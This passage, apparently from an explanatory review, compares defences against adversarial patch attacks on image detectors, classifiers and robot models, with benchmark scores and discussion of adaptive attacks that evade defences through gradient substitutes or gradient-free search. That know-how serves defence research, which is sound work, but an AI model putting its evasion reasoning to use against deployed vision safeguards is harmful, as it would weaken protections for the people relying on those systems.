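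The first signal may not measure what Jing and colleagues intended. Independence should give low mutual information, but step 3 keeps the high values, and the published steps don't reverse the scale. In small windows, the formula also gives a high value to any busy texture. Two 8 by 8 windows score the maximum of 6 bits if no pixel value repeats within either window, even if both contain unrelated noise. Two windows of plain sky score 0. PAD may therefore respond partly to busy texture, much as local gradients smoothing does.

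The method still worked well in their tests, which measured average precision, the score used for *PatchDEMUX*, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the six natural-looking patches, PAD raised the average score of the detector Faster R-CNN from 65 to 84, while the detector's score on clean pictures stayed at 96.

### A common test for eleven defences

Researchers usually test their defences on patches they chose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025). They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted these into photographs from two standard collections to produce 94,000 images. The main test used hiding attacks on people instead of traffic signs.

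The table ranks the nine defences that have no proof by their average precision for people, averaged over the 11 detectors.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | differences from clean pictures, using a generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | independence from the surroundings, uneven quality | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | patches like those in its training | 75.9 | 46.9 |
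| Local gradients smoothing | sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | patches like those in its training | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | patches like those in its training | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | extreme activations inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | differences between two restored versions | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The first three had nearly the same mean, but NutNet had a much better worst case and took less than a tenth of a second per image. PAD took about 30 seconds per image and did worse than many of the others on printed patches, because it often misidentified people as patches and blacked them out.

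Natural-looking patches from two of the attack methods were hard for every defence to counter. SAC changed the score by −0.01 points on one kind and 0.19 on the other, and PAD raised it by 9.7 and 13.4. But there was less to recover, because undefended detectors still scored 73 and 71 on these patches, compared with 34 to 44 on three artificial-looking kinds.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, although many researchers had assumed that natural-looking patches escape defences because they contain less of it. They argue instead that defences fail on patches whose overall statistics differ from those of the patches the defences were built for. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the benchmark's more varied patches raised their scores by 15 points on average. On one clothing pattern left out of that training, SAC's score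 rose from 4 to 71, but Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18 to 22.

### When the attacker knows the defence

All of these scores come from patches optimised without regard to the defence. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. PAD held up well, while SAC was easy to bypass.

Gradients largely explain the difference. SAC's marking network is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can backpropagate through both it and the detector. Adding a penalty for every marked pixel to the loss produces a patch that fools both networks. PAD counts pixel values, rounds them, applies thresholds and accepts or rejects whole regions. If a value on its map is 210 and the threshold is 200, changing the value by 1 has no effect on what PAD removes. The slope is zero, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the patch. Zheng and colleagues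 attribute PAD's resistance mainly to the complexity of SAM and to PAD's reliance on differences in meaning, which make the gradients hard to use. DIFFender resisted better than NutNet because its random noise changes from run to run.

A missing gradient makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still run the real defence in the forward pass and use the gradients of a smoother substitute in the backward pass, or search without gradients. PAD's result shows only that one set of attacks failed.

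Jedi detects a patch by its high entropy, and Z-Mask by the extreme activations it causes. Both defences should be harder to evade because these properties are closely tied to the patch's effectiveness. Zheng and colleagues found that suppressing either one also weakened the patch. Local gradients smoothing lacks this protection, since an attacker can optimise for a smoother patch.

In *PBCAT*, another ICCV paper, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran their own adaptive attacks on a Faster R-CNN that scored 37.3 without a defence. Jedi raised the score to 64.4, SAC to 57.1 and NAPGuard to 47.0, but local gradients smoothing lowered it to 24.1. SAC did better here than in the benchmark's adaptive tests; such results also depend on how good the attack is.

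### From detectors to classifiers

Most of these defences take a picture and return a cleaned one, so they can also protect a classifier. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tested several of them on classifiers, including their own DIFFender. DIFFender adds noise to a picture and has an image generator remove the noise twice, with a different text prompt each time. The two results differ most where the patch is, and the generator then repaints that area.

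They used ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly before the attack. The table gives its accuracy with patches of three sizes.

| Defence | 5% of the picture | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jedi | 67.6% | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| SAC | 84.2% | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| DIFFender | 88.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |

The general approach also works for classifiers, but the defences rank differently. DIFFender came last in the detector benchmark and first in this classifier test, which its own developers ran after tuning it on eight attacked pictures with patches of the 5% size.

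A false alarm can also do more harm to a classifier than to a detector. If a defence wrongly blackens one person in a crowd, a detector can still find the others. A classifier gives one label for the main object in the image, so blackening that object may leave nothing to recognise.

### APEX

Wang, Ni and colleagues built on PAD's approach in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (USENIX Security, 2026). They argue that a small patch is easy to miss when a defence computes statistics over a whole picture. Their method, APEX, first runs the detector with a very low confidence threshold of 0.1, because a hiding patch usually lowers the score for a person without reducing it to zero. It then searches only inside the boxes the detector returns.

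In each box, APEX combines a map of mutual information in a blurred copy with a map of sudden changes in the direction and strength of edges. Like PAD, it gets the outlines from SAM, but it repaints the patch instead of blackening it.

The scores below are averages over three attacks of each kind on the detector YOLOv3. A patch counts as located if the area the defence marked overlaps it with an intersection over union of more than 0.5.

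| Defence | Score, artificial-looking | Score, natural-looking | Located, artificial-looking | Located, natural-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 20.5 | – | – |
| SAC | 75.3 | 50.6 | 30.9% | 5.8% |
| PAD | 85.1 | 66.7 | 64.9% | 45.3% |
| APEX | 86.4 | 78.9 | 78.5% | 67.2% |

APEX barely improves on PAD for artificial-looking patches, but its lead on natural-looking ones is large. Its absolute scores need more caution, because undefended detectors scored between 20 and 30 against two of the natural-looking attacks in the APEX study but above 70 against the same attacks in the ICCV benchmark. SAC raised the score by 30 points in the APEX study while locating about one natural-looking patch in 17, yet it gained nothing on the same two attacks in the benchmark. The two studies must have applied the patches differently, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

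Wang and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks, one aimed at the boxes and one at each of the two maps. APEX did only slightly worse against these than against ordinary patches. But all three attacks were based on a method that makes artificial-looking patches, so they don't show how well APEX would handle a natural-looking patch optimised against it. The full method takes 7 to 9 seconds per image on one powerful graphics processor. It also has trouble with paintings, because brushstrokes resemble the texture of a patch. Its false positive rate on paintings was 27.5%.

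### Looking for influence on the answer

A patch works only if it influences the model's answer, so a defence can search for it by looking for influential areas. But the real object influences the answer too. An earlier defence, Digital Watermarking, altered whichever area an explanation map highlighted. When Naseer and colleagues tested it, Inception v3's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 75.6% to 52.8%, because the highlighted area in a clean picture is usually the object itself.

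An attacker can also optimise a patch to stay out of the heatmap. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* showed this in 2018 with Grad-CAM, a common method that weights each feature map by the average gradient of a class's logit with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, ordinary 64 by 64 patches contained 76.3% of the heat. The new patches contained 6.8%, less than their 8.2% share of the image area, but targeted success fell from 99.98% to 77.9%. In untargeted attacks, the classifier kept its original answer on fewer than 0.1% of photographs with either kind of patch, while the patch's share of the heat fell from 50.9% to 2.6%.

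*Concept-Based Masking* uses concepts instead of a single heatmap. To find them, it splits a ResNet-50's activations on pictures of each class into a few recurring patterns, then ranks these by how much varying each one changes the output. For a new picture, it takes the predicted class's two top-ranked concepts and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active.

The test used Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. On pictures where a patch had fooled the undefended network, the defence recovered the right answer 94% to 96% of the time for patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture. PatchCleanser, run with fewer and larger masks than usual, did so 90% to 92% of the time. Blurring only 1% of the pixels reduced the defence's success rate to between 52% and 62%, while blurring 10% lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about four percentage points.

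This is easy with ten classes, because a classifier can still tell an object from nine others without seeing its most typical parts. Blurring would probably cause more errors among ImageNet's many dog breeds. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could design a patch to manipulate the concepts, and they leave testing this to future work.

Horiba and colleagues applied a similar idea to robot models. They switched a patch on and off while a simulated robot worked, and looked for a sparse autoencoder feature that rose and fell with it. Suppressing that feature all the time did more harm than good, cutting the success rate without a patch by 19 percentage points. So they trained a simple classifier to detect the patch from the model's internal activations, and suppressed the feature only when the classifier detected it. The classifier caught the patch 82% to 85% of the time, with false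 alarms below 1%.

The defence modestly raised the success rate of π0.5, by 6.4 points to 32.4%, when the patch appeared ten times during a task. When the patch appeared three times, the gain was 2.4 points, which could be chance in 500 runs. Giving the defence the exact times the patch was present helped little, so it is weaker at suppressing the patch than at detecting it. For a second model, SmolVLA, the defence raised the success rate by about one point under attack and lowered it by almost five points when there was no attack.

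### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training leaves the patch in place and teaches the model to answer correctly despite it. The team that pasted the traffic light onto the bee tested this on a small scale in 2021. For each of five pairs of similar classes, they made 1,024 pictures and added attacks to half of them, split equally between the two classes so that the network couldn't use the presence of an attack as a clue. After training, accuracy at telling the two classes apart was 60 percentage points higher for patches, and 42 points higher on average across three kinds of attack. Because the network had only two possible answers, these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a classifier with 1,000.

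PBCAT applies the idea to object detectors. Each training picture gets two kinds of change:

- **A broken-up patch.** The method chooses a random square inside a person or other object, divides it into 64 pieces and alters the half with the largest gradients. Each object has a 50% chance of getting one.
- **Faint noise.** It also changes every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255, in whichever direction increases the detector's error.

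Under adaptive attack, this training raised Faster R-CNN's score from 37.3 to 77.6, compared with 64.4 for Jedi. The score on clean photographs fell from 96.2 to 95.4. Two attacks that cover a person's clothes with a pattern reduced the undefended detector's score almost to zero. The trained detector scored 60.2 and 56.4 against them, while none of the defences that clean the picture scored above 6 against either.

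These gains depended on training with faint noise as well as patches. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, the score under patch attack was 35.4, slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8. The benefit also varies between detectors. On FCOS, the full method raised the score only from 53.9 to 58.0.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a step that splits the picture into frequencies. With this defence, Faster R-CNN scored at least 89.6 against every natural-looking patch tested, but these were ready-made patches that had not been adapted to the defence.

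### An ordinary photograph pasted in

The natural-looking patches in these studies were made by an optimisation procedure, usually with an image generator, and may contain patterns that an ordinary photograph lacks. No known study tests these defences on an unaltered photograph chosen because the model confuses it with something else. The table gives the most likely outcomes of such a test, based on how each defence works.

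| Defence | Would it react to a pasted photograph of a baseball? |
|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | Only if the ball has more sharp detail than its surroundings |
| SAC and other trained patch finders | Probably not, since they learned from optimised patches |
| PAD | Perhaps, if the ball comes from a file with different compression; less likely if a camera photographs a real ball in the scene |
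| APEX | Perhaps at the edges, but only inside the boxes it searches |
| Concept-based masking | Yes, if the ball dominates the answer |
| Detect and Suppress | Probably not, since its feature tracks one optimised patch per model |
| Adversarial training | It detects nothing, but may weaken the model's reliance on the feature |

Influence seems the most promising signal, but the earlier whale example shows a difficulty. A ball covering 9 of the image's 49 cells changed the model's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The ball supplied 63 units of evidence for the shark, while the other 40 cells, mostly sea, supplied 160. A defence that removes whatever contributes most to "shark" might therefore blur the water and leave the ball in place.

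The closest test used stickers. An attack called RHDE takes an ordinary sticker, such as a cartoon, and searches for the most damaging position without changing its pattern. Wei, Kang and colleagues found that Inception v3, defended by DIFFender, correctly classified 53.5% of pictures with these stickers, compared with 88.3% of pictures with optimised patches made like the toaster sticker. For a transformer, Swin-S, the figures were 70.3% and 94.5%. An unaltered pattern can be harder to defend against than an optimised one. But nobody chose these stickers for their meaning to the classifier, and the search may have favoured positions that hide part of the object.

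Adversarial training would be easy to test in the same way. Three of the five pairs in the 2021 experiment, those using the baseball, the noodles and the locomotive, came from the activation atlas. Pasting these objects into images before and after training would show whether resistance to generated patches extends to real objects.

An attacker who uses photographs also avoids the obstacle that protected PAD, because choosing a photograph requires no gradient through the defence. SNAFUE's last step already tests 15,000 insertions for each pair of classes. Running them all through PAD first, at 30 seconds each, would take one computer a little over five days.
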